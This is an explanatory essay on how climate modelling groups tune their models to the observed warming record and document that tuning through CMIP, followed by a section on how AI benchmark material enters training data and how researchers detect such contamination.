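Simulated warming then followed the observed record closely on average, both in 100 runs of one version of the model and in 10 runs of the next. Since the team had aimed at this result, the match adds little evidence that the model is right. The sensitivity of 2.8 K needs the same caution, because the team used its "collective experience as of the year 2014" to steer the model towards 3 K. Anyone who averages the sensitivities of many models to estimate the Earth's would be including this steered value.

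Mauritsen and Roeckner also estimated past warming without the retuning. In a simplified model with a sensitivity of 7 K, the planet warms about 0.5 K more than it did. The equation gives a similar answer. With their values, κ is about 0.96 and λ moves from −1.65 to −0.85, which raises past warming by 44%, while the sensitivity rises two and a half times. Because the ocean absorbs much of the extra heat, even a large error in sensitivity produces a modest error in past warming.

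### Between tuned and untuned

The Hamburg team knowingly tuned its model to the warming record and documented what it did. Most uses of the record are less direct, and some would be easier for a modeller to report than others.

Modellers can also tune to past warming indirectly, through a quantity that stands in for it. Before connecting a new atmosphere to an ocean, they can calculate its forcing and its feedback separately, and the ratio of the two gives a rough idea of how much the full model will warm. GFDL kept this ratio in its new atmosphere close to that of the older CM2. *Response to Second Review* (2017), written when a reviewer pressed Schmidt and his co-authors on the point, explains that GFDL did so because CM2 had simulated historical warming reasonably well. Held asks whether a group is tuning to the record if it rejects a change that would push this ratio the wrong way, even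 though nobody has simulated the twentieth century. Despite GFDL's choice of ratio, its new model, CM3, warmed too little to match the record.

It is even harder to classify a limit on one component of a model as tuning to past warming or not. The modelling group at the US Department of Energy weakens the effect of aerosols on clouds if it exceeds 1.5 watts per square metre, because a stronger effect would be inconsistent with observed warming. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado applied a limit of the same size to its net aerosol forcing, but cited the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If both groups had to disclose whether past warming was a target, the Department of Energy would have to answer yes, while the Colorado centre could answer no. The UK Met Office does not use historical runs for tuning, but it added improvements to its CMIP6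 model to make sure that the total forcing up to the present was positive, since a negative total would have cooled the simulated planet.

Modellers can also use the twentieth-century warming record to choose between components. If two cloud schemes do equally well on the listed targets, a group may keep the one that simulates the century's warming more believably. Schmidt and colleagues call this model selection and accept that it can act as implicit tuning, though others might see it as ordinary development. A centre might also decide not to release a model because of how it compares with the record.

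Mauritsen and Roeckner looked for signs that this had happened. Sensitivity equals the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by −λ, so small random differences in λ should occasionally produce a very sensitive model. With a forcing of 4, a λ of −1.2 gives a sensitivity of 3.3 K, while −1.8 gives 2.2 K and −0.6 gives 6.7 K. The CMIP3 and CMIP5 models fit the expected spread reasonably well, except that very sensitive ones are missing. Modellers may have discarded them, which the Hamburg group came close to doing when it retuned its 7 K version. There may also have been too few models to expect one, or the statistical argument may not hold at high sensitivities. Several CMIP6 models had higher sensitivities, which Mauritsen and Roeckner attribute mainly to a field-wide change in how models represent clouds outside the tropics.

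Knowledge of past warming can also influence when a group stops developing its model. Modellers keep working after a poor historical run, but have little reason to explore other plausible settings if their first run looks good. Held asks whether being satisfied with a first attempt is itself "a form of implicit tuning". Before the Max Planck Institute began explicit tuning, its modellers long saw no need to add the effect of aerosols on clouds because their simulated warming already looked reasonable without it. Their model therefore reflected what they knew about the past, even though they had changed no parameters.

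Finally, a team may use the historical record to choose which finished run to show. The developers of the French IPSL model did not use historical simulations to develop their CMIP6 version, but they chose which of about twelve runs to list first by comparing them with a few observed features of the period. This is close to selection exposure in AI.

### How many groups tune to the record

In October 2016 the journalist Paul Voosen wrote in *Science* that modellers had calibrated nearly every model "precisely" to twentieth-century climate records. He quoted Held as saying, "It's fair to say all models have tuned it." Held replied that he did not remember using the word "precisely", which suggests overfitting. He clarified that models that fit the record well have probably had some tuning, "implicit if not explicit", because aerosol forcing and sensitivity remain so uncertain.

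Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, objected more strongly on RealClimate. He pointed out that the CMIP5 models gave warming trends for 1900–1999 from 0.25 to 1.17 degrees, a range far too wide for a group of precisely tuned models. This is good evidence against Voosen's claim but not against Held's, which concerns only the models that fit well. A few groups could also have tuned their models closely while the others produced the spread.

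Schmidt also discussed the Hamburg model. He thought that avoiding a sensitivity of 7 K was probably justified, because plenty of other evidence rules out so high a value, but that tuning to one specific value was not. Mauritsen and Roeckner later answered that their target was the temperature record and that changing the sensitivity was only a way to match it. This is a fair account of their purpose, but in practice they checked each version against a sensitivity of 3 K.

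The poll of 23 modelling centres by Hourdin and colleagues did not settle how common the practice is. Eight centres (35%) rated twentieth-century warming as very important to decisive in developing their models, seven (30%) said they would not consider it at all, and the other eight gave it some lesser weight.

Published accounts describe these groups differently. Schmidt wrote on RealClimate that, according to the same poll, about half the groups leave transient changes out of their tuning so that they can test the model on them later. He may have included centres that gave the record only slight weight, or meant changes over time in general. Mauritsen and Roeckner report the 30% figure and say that the six American centres studied by Schmidt and colleagues agreed that the record should play no part. But according to that study's abstract, the centres differ significantly in their "explicit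 use of the historical transient record", and the Department of Energy's limit on aerosols illustrates the difference.

When the study appeared in September 2017, Schmidt wrote on Twitter that he was tired of explaining that climate models "don't tune to 20th Century temperature trends". The journal editor who had handled it responded on the blog julesandjames (2017). The editor agreed that modellers do not repeatedly run the twentieth century and adjust parameters until the curve fits, and was happy to believe that some teams send their first historical runs to CMIP. But the editor had seen other groups run the period earlier, get a poor result and redesign parts of the model. On balance, the editor preferred Held's description to Schmidt's, but accepted that "untuned" might be close enough to the truth.

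Much of this disagreement is about the word "tuning". Schmidt and colleagues restrict it to changes within a fixed model structure, which excludes the redesign that the editor saw. They also distinguish targets from monitored quantities, which modellers watch during development and act on only if the values fall outside an acceptable range. Even then, modellers usually investigate what went wrong before changing the code. Monitoring a quantity can still rule out bad models, which makes a match less surprising. The paper's reviewer had the same difficulty with the word and asked whether one passage meant "no tuning or no fine tuning". The authors replied that there had been no tuning and added this to the text.

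Mauritsen and Roeckner think modelling centres must document how far the warming record influenced their decisions, whatever their view of tuning to it. Held also favours transparency but doubts that a full history of a model's development would be worth most scientists' time. His point is strongest for implicit tuning, because a team cannot list what it would have done differently had it not known the observed warming. But it can report whether it simulated the twentieth century before it finished the model, and what it changed afterwards. The Hamburg team reports this, along with the limits outside which it would have rejected a version of the model.

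### Evidence that nobody used

A team that tunes a model to total warming may not have tuned it to the timing of that warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner strengthened aerosol cooling in their simplified 7 K model from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre. This gave roughly the right warming over the whole period, but the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, whereas greenhouse warming rose more steadily, so the cooling could not offset the warming throughout. Several sensitive CMIP6 models are also too cold in those decades.

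A match with observations is not always so revealing. Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020) report that CM4.0, a later GFDL model with fairly high sensitivity, agrees with observations of both recent warming and ocean heat uptake. Heat uptake is also a weak test in the Hamburg example. The energy imbalance in 2011 was 0.76 watts per square metre in the version with normal sensitivity and 0.80 in the version with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling, both within the measured range of 0.71 ± 0.10 for 2005–2015.

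Climates of the distant past can separate models more sharply. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, large ice sheets and low carbon dioxide kept the planet cold for long enough that the ocean had largely adjusted, so κ can be left out of the calculation. There was also no industrial pollution to obscure differences between models. If the ice sheets and low carbon dioxide together produced a forcing of −6 watts per square metre, the high-sensitivity model in the table cools by 7.5 K and the low-sensitivity model by 3.75 K. The two models agreed exactly about the twentieth century, but here they differ by nearly 4 K.

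Scientists infer ice-age temperatures from indirect evidence such as the chemistry of ice and fossil shells, and the forcing is also uncertain. Feedbacks may also depend on how warm the planet is. In the Hamburg model, λ averages −1.65 for small changes and weakens by 0.04 for each degree of warming. If the same rule held for cooling, λ would be −1.85 in a world 5 K colder, so a model could pass the ice-age test and still be somewhat wrong about future warming.

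Mauritsen and Roeckner, who can now change a model's sensitivity, suggest deliberately building versions with unusually high or low values and comparing them with both the temperature record and evidence from past climates. That would show which observations can distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one. Whether past climates count as independent evidence for a particular model depends on how its makers chose its sensitivity. Evidence from past climates helps to determine the range of sensitivities that scientists find believable, so a team that rejects a version for falling outside that range has already relied on that evidence to some extent.

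## How climate modellers came to record their tuning, and how many did

For most of the history of climate modelling, modellers had no regular place to record their tuning. They mentioned their targets in papers, if at all. In the late 2010s CMIP, the project through which modelling centres share their output, added questions about tuning to its standard documentation. The one published count of responses suggests that most groups still had not completed the documentation four years later.

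### From a paragraph to a paper

Schmidt recalled on RealClimate that modellers used to describe tuning briefly, inside the long papers that introduced a new model. He cited the 2006 paper on the NASA model he works on as one example. Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also covered tuning, but in little depth. Readers who wanted to compare how several groups tuned their models had to gather short passages from many sources.

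Schmidt thought *Tuning the climate of a global model*, a 2012 study from the Max Planck Institute, was perhaps the first article solely about tuning. It explains how the researchers closed the model's energy balance and adjusted its global mean temperature, and it names other things that modellers try to match, such as sea ice, clouds and winds. It also presents three differently tuned versions of the model to show that more than one set of parameter values would work, which a paragraph in a model description seldom does.

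CMIP was then in its fifth phase, CMIP5, and had just begun to document models formally. Earth System Documentation (ES-DOC), the project that builds CMIP's documentation system, gives the history in *Formal documentation for CMIP6* (2017). Before CMIP5, people who used model output relied on personal contacts, websites, internal documents and papers, and filled the gaps with a "form of institutional wisdom". For CMIP5, two projects called Metafor and Curator created a standard format for describing models, and modelling groups entered their descriptions through an online questionnaire.

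CMIP5 did not require modelling groups to describe their tuning, as Hourdin and colleagues later pointed out. A group could therefore complete its documentation without naming a single tuning target. The questionnaire was nevertheless long. ES-DOC concluded that the volume of information had intimidated modellers, and that having to finish everything before publishing any of it had held them back. Much of the software also arrived late, and quality control came even later. ES-DOC still thought that some of the information collected was excellent.

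### Why modellers wrote so little

Modellers seldom reported tuning, although nearly every centre in the 2014 poll adjusted parameters. Hourdin and colleagues suggested that modellers tended to regard tuning as engineering, a necessary but slightly embarrassing job that did not deserve a publication. They added that some may have worried that discussing it would help people who dispute climate projections.

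In a 2016 article in *Science*, Paul Voosen gave this second reason more weight and called tuning a taboo. Bjorn Stevens, who worked on the 2012 study, told him that "the community became defensive" and that it feared others would use the subject unfairly. Schmidt replied on RealClimate that the general claim was "demonstrably untrue", because modellers had discussed tuning widely in papers and on that blog, though he allowed that it might reflect some people's opinion.

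The two accounts are partly compatible. Schmidt's examples show that a modeller could write about tuning before 2012, but he also says the descriptions were brief and hard to compare. Stevens's remark would explain why some were brief. Neither man gave a count of modellers who kept quiet out of fear, so it is hard to say how much of the silence came from worry about critics and how much from a belief that nobody would be interested.

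Voosen also reported a commercial reason for limiting disclosure. The UK Met Office sells weather forecasts produced with its climate model, and revealing too much about the code might help competitors. Schmidt doubted that this described the Met Office's position. He agreed that some centres restrict access to their code, but did not think they could keep doing so if they wanted governments to use their results in making policy.

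In 2017 Schmidt and colleagues described an increasing recognition that tuning had to become more transparent, both for people who use model output and for other developers. They were concerned that readers might credit a model with predicting something its developers had tuned it to match, or dismiss a real prediction as the result of tuning.

### The questions in the CMIP6 form

Hourdin and colleagues ended their article by recommending ways to make tuning more transparent, and they wanted modelling groups to document their tuning strategy and targets for CMIP6. V. Balaji, a co-author, was also a principal investigator of ES-DOC, which was then designing the CMIP6 forms.

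ES-DOC planned a form for each of eight model domains, including the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land surface, and a top-level form for the whole model. Ocean specialists would need to describe only the ocean, and a group could publish one part before the others were ready. The plan lists tuning among the key properties that groups should describe in the domain forms. ES-DOC also offered to fill in the new forms from a model's CMIP5 description, but that probably saved little work on tuning, since CMIP5 had not required groups to describe it.

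The top-level form that ES-DOC (2018) prepared for CIESM, a Chinese model, has 85 entries, of which 42 are compulsory. Six concern tuning.

| Entry | Status | What the group writes |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Compulsory | The main targets and the reasons for them, the weight given to overall climate compared with individual processes, and any conflict with the tuning of single parameterizations |
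| Global mean metrics | Optional | A list of global averages used in tuning |
| Regional metrics | Optional | A list of regional averages and features, such as the strength of an ocean circulation |
| Trend metrics | Optional | A list of observed trends used in tuning, such as those of the twentieth century |
| Energy balance | Compulsory | Whether the group balanced each component separately or the connected model |
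| Fresh water balance | Compulsory | The same, for fresh water |

An ICON-A modeller, for example, would put outgoing heat, reflected sunlight and average cloud cover in the global list, and cloud cover over the southeast Pacific in the regional list. The Hamburg team, which deliberately matched its model to past warming, would put the temperature record in the list of trends.

The instructions for the general description also call for groups to report "any struggle with a parameter value" that they had to push to its limits to fix a particular fault. This is useful because a parameter at the edge of its plausible range is a sign that modellers may be using it to hide an error elsewhere. But it depends on the group's candour, since nobody outside the group knows which parameters caused a struggle.

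A separate compulsory entry covers flux corrections, which are heat or water that modellers artificially add at the sea surface to stop a model from drifting. Schmidt thinks adding them is quite different from choosing a value within a parameter's reasonable range. According to his RealClimate summary of the 2014 poll, two thirds of the groups disagreed with using flux corrections.

The optional entries would help an outside reader most. Nearly every centre tunes the energy balance, so a reader can guess that it was a target without looking at the form. Centres differ far more over tuning to past warming, as the 2014 poll found.

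The probabilities used earlier for tuned and untuned matches give an idea of how much information a reader loses when an entry is blank. Suppose a reader gives a model a 0.50 chance of being good and then learns that it matches past warming. If the reader assumes that only the eight of the 23 polled centres with a strong interest in the warming record tuned to it, the chance that this model's makers did so is 8/23, and the reader's belief that the model is good rises to 0.71. If the reader also counts the eight centres with a weaker interest, the chance is 16/23 and belief rises to 0.59. A completed entry would raise belief to 0.90 if the group had not used the record, or to only 0.51 if it had. The probabilities for tuned and untuned matches are invented, but the optional entry on the warming record clearly matters more than the compulsory one on the energy balance.

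An empty list is also ambiguous, because ES-DOC allowed groups to enter any number of trends, including none. A blank could mean that a group used no trends or that it skipped the question. Asking every group to enter either a list or the word "none" would have avoided this, and a form for AI scores would need the same precaution.

Some kinds of tuning fit none of the lists. The Princeton laboratory kept its model's ratio of forcing to feedback close to an older model's. That ratio is not an observed trend, so a modeller could honestly leave it out of the trend list. The same applies to the US Department of Energy's limit on aerosol cooling. Both could go in the general description, where the group decides how much to write. The top-level form also has no entry for the number of versions that a group tried and rejected.

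Some scientists wanted more specific questions. *Tuning CMIP6 extension*, a request in an online issue tracker, lists what sea-ice researchers hoped to learn: which simulations a group had used to tune its ice (of 1850, the twentieth century or the twenty-first), which parameters it had changed, and whether it had aimed for a certain thickness, a certain area or the trend at the end of the twentieth century. The answers would show readers which parts of the sea-ice record had not been used to tune a model.

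### How many models had a completed description

ES-DOC aimed to release its tools in June 2017 and "invited" each modelling group to appoint an officer to organise the work. On 9 December 2021, Hassell, Guilyardi and colleagues reported in *CMIP Documentation* to the international working group that oversees CMIP that coverage was "lower than hoped".

| Type of document | Coverage | Who had to supply the information |
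|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100% | ES-DOC |
| Simulations and groups of simulations | 0%, expected to reach 100% | Software, from the data files, with some additions by modelling groups |
| Models | 26% | Modelling groups |
| Computers | 21% | Modelling groups |
| Computing performance | 0% | Modelling groups |
| How far each run followed the experiment's rules | 0% | Modelling groups, where they had departed from the rules or CMIP asked for details |

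The 26% is the only figure here that bears on tuning, but Hassell and colleagues did not state whether it is a share of all CMIP6 models or of all the model forms. ES-DOC let groups publish one domain at a time, so a model might count as documented when only part of it was. If the figure is a share of models, about three quarters had no published description in ES-DOC, and so no description of tuning there. The remaining quarter had to complete the general entry on tuning only if they had reached the top-level form, and they could still leave the three lists empty. The share of CMIP6 models with a list of trends in the ES-DOC archive was probably well below 26%.

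The result is weaker evidence of secrecy than it may seem. A group with nothing to hide about tuning still had to describe dozens of other properties, and the percentages for computers are even lower, though few groups could have wanted to conceal which supercomputer they used. Some of the zeros may be from groups that were waiting for tools. Hassell and colleagues reported that ES-DOC was behind schedule, had delivered parts of its software between late 2018 and mid-2021, and was still developing the rest. But the form for CIESM was ready in February 2018, so the delay is a less convincing explanation for missing model descriptions.

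Groups also faced little consequence for leaving a form unfinished. ES-DOC designed the system so that they could publish their simulations before the other documents existed. Every CMIP6 data file linked to a documentation page for that run, which Hassell and colleagues considered an important innovation that CMIP should repeat. But a user who followed the link to learn how a group had tuned its model would often have found no model description.

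The forms were also less useful because many were not finished in time for the next IPCC report. In its 2017 plan, ES-DOC expected CMIP to set a deadline for information about how runs had followed the rules, so that the report could use it. The IPCC published its volume on the physical science in August 2021. Four months later, none of that information was available and three quarters of the model documentation was still missing.

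### The compulsory record in CMIP7

Hassell and colleagues concluded from CMIP6 that high coverage "across agreed parts of the project" had to be a realistic goal, and that the burden of documentation on modelling groups would remain a concern. CMIP's organisers then reduced the documentation and made it compulsory.

The new record is the Essential Model Documentation (EMD), originally called Minimum Viable Documentation. According to CMIP's annual report for 2023–24, a task team proposed it to make model documentation more consistently available. Hassell and Levavasseur (2024) explained in a June draft of *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7* that the record is truly useful only if every model has one, so CMIP would not let a group publish its data without it.

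CMIP built the rule into its registration process, which requires a group to supply its model's EMD. The model receives its official identifier only after software checks the entries and a person reviews them. The group also needs labels for the grids on which it reports output. The standard data files contain both the identifier and the grid labels, and the shared archive does not accept files from unregistered models. The archive was ready for CMIP7 data by 4 June 2026, when CMIP (2026) reminded groups to finish registering their models and grids before submitting data.

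This is a much stronger incentive than an invitation to appoint an officer. A centre spends months of supercomputer time on its simulations, and without the EMD other scientists cannot find the results in the archive. The arrangement also takes up modellers' time. CMIP advised groups to start about a month before preparing their data, scheduled drop-in sessions for modellers, and offered meetings with the EMD team to those under significant time pressure. It also asked submitters to spend around half an hour a week reviewing other groups' submissions.

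The EMD does not cover tuning, however. Hassell and Levavasseur's draft asks for a model's name, family, version, components, calendar, release year and references, with a short scientific description. For each component, it also asks for the source code, the connections to other components, and many details of the grid. *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025), published as version 1.0 that December, is likewise meant to give a high-level description without burdening those who provide it.

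CMIP (2026) lists ten entries in the version 1.0 record for a whole model, none of them about tuning. Seven are compulsory: the name, the family, the release year, the calendars, the components the model simulates, a record for each of those components, and at least one reference. The optional entries are a description, the components the modellers left out, and the components they represented with fixed values. CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* lists nine types of linked record, for grids, components, families of models and complete models, but none for tuning.

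According to the same guide, the finished record contains enough information to reconstruct what a group ran. That may be right for the configuration. From the exact version of ICON-A's code, a reader could learn that the fall-speed coefficient for ice is 2.25, but not that the team had lowered it from 2.5 or which energy flows they were trying to match. In the 2024 draft, a group can also mark its source code as private, in which case the reader may not be able to find even the coefficient.

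There are understandable reasons to leave tuning out of the record. Software can check that a grid has a whole number of boxes. CMIP expects a review to take five minutes, which is long enough for a volunteer to check a model's family or release year but not to tell that a group has omitted a tuning target. An entry on tuning would also take far longer to write than most of the others, and CMIP wanted a record that every group would complete.

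A short tuning question would still have been possible. Hassell and Levavasseur's draft allows easy questions in the description of each component, such as whether emissions or concentrations drive the aerosols. "Did you use observed warming since 1850 to adjust or choose this model?" would be about as short, although some groups would find it hard to answer, as the disputes over indirect tuning and model selection show. But a compulsory "yes", "no" or "partly" for every model would be more useful to readers than detailed answers for a quarter of them.

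The organisers could also collect tuning information separately. In the 2024 draft, Hassell and Levavasseur expected further detail to come from either separate ES-DOC documentation or a group's own references. CMIP's guidance for CMIP7 now refers readers to the references. CMIP's updates to modelling groups from mid-February to early June 2026 include a separate spreadsheet about their computers' energy use, but no request for a tuning record.

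### Tuning in published papers

CMIP7's compulsory references point readers to papers, where modellers recorded tuning before CMIP6. Papers have become much more informative since then. The paper that introduced UKESM1, a British model in CMIP6, describes how the developers tuned it. The Hamburg team explained why it aimed for a sensitivity near 3 K and which changes failed. The French IPSL group disclosed how it chose which historical run to list first, a choice that none of the six tuning entries in the CMIP6 form covers.

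A good paper can therefore contain more than the form asked for, such as the order in which the group made its decisions and why it accepted one fault to remove another. But each group chooses what to discuss. If one paper lists three targets and another lists ten, a reader can't tell whether the second group tuned to more observations or wrote a more complete account. A paper that doesn't mention past warming leaves the same doubt as a blank entry in the form.

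Schmidt and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by describing six American centres in one paper, so readers could compare their missions and tuning targets. Such a study needs a modeller at each centre who knows what happened and is willing to take part. It also goes out of date when the centres release new models. CMIP7 requires a reference for each model, which will help readers find papers that describe tuning, but a group can meet this requirement with a paper that never discusses it.

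### Using the records to compare models

The practical case for a tuning record is strongest when scientists combine many models. Some analyses give more weight to models that agree better with observations. Schmidt argued on RealClimate that anyone who weights models this way must know whether the agreement came from tuning or from the basic physics.

The two invented models compared earlier show how much this could matter. Both match past warming exactly, but when the forcing reaches 4 watts per square metre, one has warmed by 2.5 K and the other by 1.7 K. A scheme that considers only the match gives them equal weight and an average of 2.1 K. Suppose instead that the scheme weights each model by how much its match raises the odds that it is good. With the earlier probabilities, an untuned match multiplies the odds by 9 and a tuned match by 1.06. For the same simulations, the average is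 then 2.4 K if only the less sensitive model was tuned to past warming, and 1.8 K if only the more sensitive one was.

Tuning is not always a reason to give a model less weight. Schmidt pointed out that weather forecasts improve when they start from conditions closer to observations, and that something similar may hold for some climate predictions. Projections of Arctic sea ice depend heavily on how much ice a model has today, so tuning the model to today's ice may improve its projections. The match would then be poor evidence about the model's physics but a good reason to use the model for that projection. To make either judgement, an analyst would need to know what the model was tuned to match.

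ES-DOC built a tool for comparing model descriptions side by side. In 2021, ES-DOC's web services had about 1,000 visitors a month, including people reading and updating notices of errors in the data. The main comparisons of tuning practice came from two studies that did not use the CMIP6 forms. Hourdin and colleagues polled the centres in 2014, and Schmidt and colleagues gathered their information directly from the six American centres. Mauritsen and Roeckner relied on those two studies when they discussed in 2020 how many groups tune to past warming.

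Low coverage makes the forms hard to use for this purpose even if the answers are good. An analyst who wanted to weight the models in CMIP6 would have had no ES-DOC description for most of them. Leaving those models out would bias the result if groups that complete the forms tend to tune differently from those that don't. Hassell and colleagues saw that the burden on modellers, the coverage and the services for users were "not independent". With so many gaps, the archive is of little use to analysts, which leaves groups little reason to spend time on the forms.

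Daniel Williamson, a statistician at the University of Exeter and a co-author of the article by Hourdin and colleagues, told Voosen that centres should submit several versions of their models, each with a different tuning strategy. Schmidt agreed and hoped that many groups would do it for CMIP6. An analyst could then measure how much the tuning changes a projection without relying on anyone's description of it. The Max Planck Institute and the Princeton laboratory had each already published three versions of one model. The method takes more computing, because each extra version needs its own set of simulations, and the centre still has to say which observations it used for each one.

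## Training exposure: when the test was in the training data

A developer can train a model on a benchmark without knowing it, so stating the training exposure of a cited metric takes some investigation. The developer needs to find out whether the tasks or their answers were in any of its training data, how many there were, how closely the text matched, and which stage of training used them. Some of this is in purchase records and the notes of staff who chose the data, and the developer has to find the rest by searching the data or testing the model.

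### How test material gets into the data

Much training exposure comes from the web text that developers use for pretraining. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine covering 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and used it to look for 24 benchmarks. Some benchmark authors had taken their tasks from the internet, so the originals were already there. Websites and quizzes had copied questions from benchmarks, and researchers had quoted sample questions in papers and blog posts. A few benchmark questions happened to match text written elsewhere.

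Developers also train on benchmark material on purpose, often within the rules. Many benchmarks have a public training set, which anyone may use, and a separate test set. A model trained on the public set has practised the format and usual tricks of the test questions without seeing the questions themselves. The developer knows it used the training set and can easily report it.

Training tasks that imitate a benchmark are harder to classify. *MemGym* (2026) describes SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 programming tasks for training, with working software environments and tests. They resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark in which a model must fix real faults in public software. Training on them is a reasonable way to teach programming. But developers can also buy tasks from outside firms or have a model write them, and tasks made by changing the names and numbers in benchmark questions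 are close copies. A developer that buys tasks without asking how they were written cannot tell whether they are close copies.

Many developers start from the weights of an existing model and train it further, so the new model inherits the earlier one's exposure. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further training hides what a model saw in pretraining. It used open models with known training data and a detector that scores how familiar a dataset is to the model. For the Pythia models, a seen dataset outscored an unseen one 96.8% of the time, both before and after fine-tuning. For OLMo 7B, the figure fell from 91.0% to 85.9%. A developer that builds on someone else's model therefore needs the original developer's exposure record as well as its own.

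### Searching the data

The most common search looks for matching sequences of words or characters. Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and counted how many pieces appeared in the text. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared and "clean" if fewer than 20% did. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for six benchmarks in three collections of text.

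| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

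The method produces few false alarms. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the matches and found that 1% to 3% were unrelated text, usually because the question was very short. The method misses far more contaminated questions than it wrongly flags. A piece of 50 characters holds about eight words, so changing every seventh word of a question would break nearly every piece, and the question would count as clean. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that removing matching sequences is not enough, because paraphrases, translations and variants of test questions still get through.

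The search also finds only what is in the collection. The 0.2% figure for SWE-bench refers to the task descriptions in a crawl of web pages. The corrected code is in software repositories, which many model developers train on separately. Later tests of finished models suggest far greater exposure.

A search by embedding similarity can catch some of the reworded copies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer flags any training passage whose embedding is close enough to that of a test question. But two different algebra problems may also have close embeddings, so a loose threshold flags ordinary practice material, while a strict one misses paraphrases. A reported overlap therefore means little without the threshold and some examples of the flagged passages.

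Benchmark creators can make the search easier by putting a canary string in their files, a long random sequence that would appear nowhere else. Model developers can then remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on such a document. But this filter misses copies of the questions that lack the string, and a blog post that quotes three questions is unlikely to include it.

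### Testing the finished model

Outsiders cannot search a company's training data, so they look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. Lau and colleagues have a model predict the next word of a document twice, once from the preceding text alone and once after also showing it three similar documents. The extra documents usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text, but on memorised text they often make the model get words wrong that it had right before. Only about a tenth of predictions switch from right to wrong or the reverse, so the researchers choose 16 promising positions in each document. Across 11 open models, datasets seen in training scored higher than unseen ones 95.2% of the time.

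The method worked much less well on five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied like an assistant answering a question 93% of the time and produced the expected word only about 1% of the time. The results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6 did not clearly separate text that the researchers expected the models to have seen from text written in 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 text on any of the five models, although it is widely copied online. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict common text so well that extra examples make little difference.

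Other detectors have similar trouble with benchmarks, even on open models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models, and they were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One part of the study tested whether they could tell if Pythia models had trained on particular sections of the Pile, where the answer is known. CoDeC gave "yes" in all 32 cases and was right in half. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28, but it needs a comparison set that closely resembles the benchmark and that the model has certainly not seen. Without one, a difference in style can be mistaken for exposure. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace a transparent record of where the data came from.

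A negative result is especially hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate roughly the smallest exposed fraction of a benchmark that a detector will usually find:

smallest fraction ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of tasks tested, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen tasks, measured in standard deviations. The constant gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding real exposure. With 500 tasks, the smallest detectable fraction is 11% if e is 1 and 22% if e is 0.5. Even with an e of 1, an auditor would need about 62,000 tasks to find exposure of 1%, more than almost any benchmark has. These figures are rough, because the formula's recommended sample sizes failed in all nine cases that passed the study's validity checks. The statement "We found no evidence of contamination"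 could therefore be true of a benchmark with one in ten of its tasks in the training data.

Some types of exposure are also easier to detect than others. Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 200 questions from SQuAD and compared its behaviour on them with its behaviour on 200 others. Exact copies left the clearest trace, paraphrases a weaker one and copies with shuffled words the weakest. Exposure that a word search misses is also harder to detect from the model's behaviour.

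Another approach is to look for a gap between a model's scores on tasks published before its data cutoff, the date when its training text ends, and its scores on tasks published afterwards. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) did this for questions about software projects and concluded that models often succeeded by remembering answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Some responses repeated the accepted answer almost word for word. However, a gap may also appear because newer tasks are harder or about less familiar subjects, and some companies do not publish the cutoff.

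Researchers can avoid the problem of dates by rewriting old tasks. *RepoReasoner* (2026) changed the inputs and outputs of code problems while keeping the logic the same, and every model scored lower on the new versions. Memorization probably explains part of the drop. But some of the rewritten problems contained invalid values that programmers rarely see, which may have made them harder even for a model that had never seen the originals.

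Comparing models helps to rule out such explanations. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measures how much of a model's code also appears, in runs of 12 consecutive code symbols or words, in the public project on which the task is based. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. If the matches arose only because there is one natural way to write the program, the other models should have exceeded 50% on some tasks too. The difference points to exposure, but it does not establish how much exposure raised the scores.

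### o3 and the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, announced on 20 December 2024 that OpenAI's new model o3 had solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%.

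The announcement, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. OpenAI had given no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Readers of the disclosure know that part of the rise from 5% to 75.7% may have come from practice on similar puzzles. Without it, they could attribute the whole rise to a better ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems.

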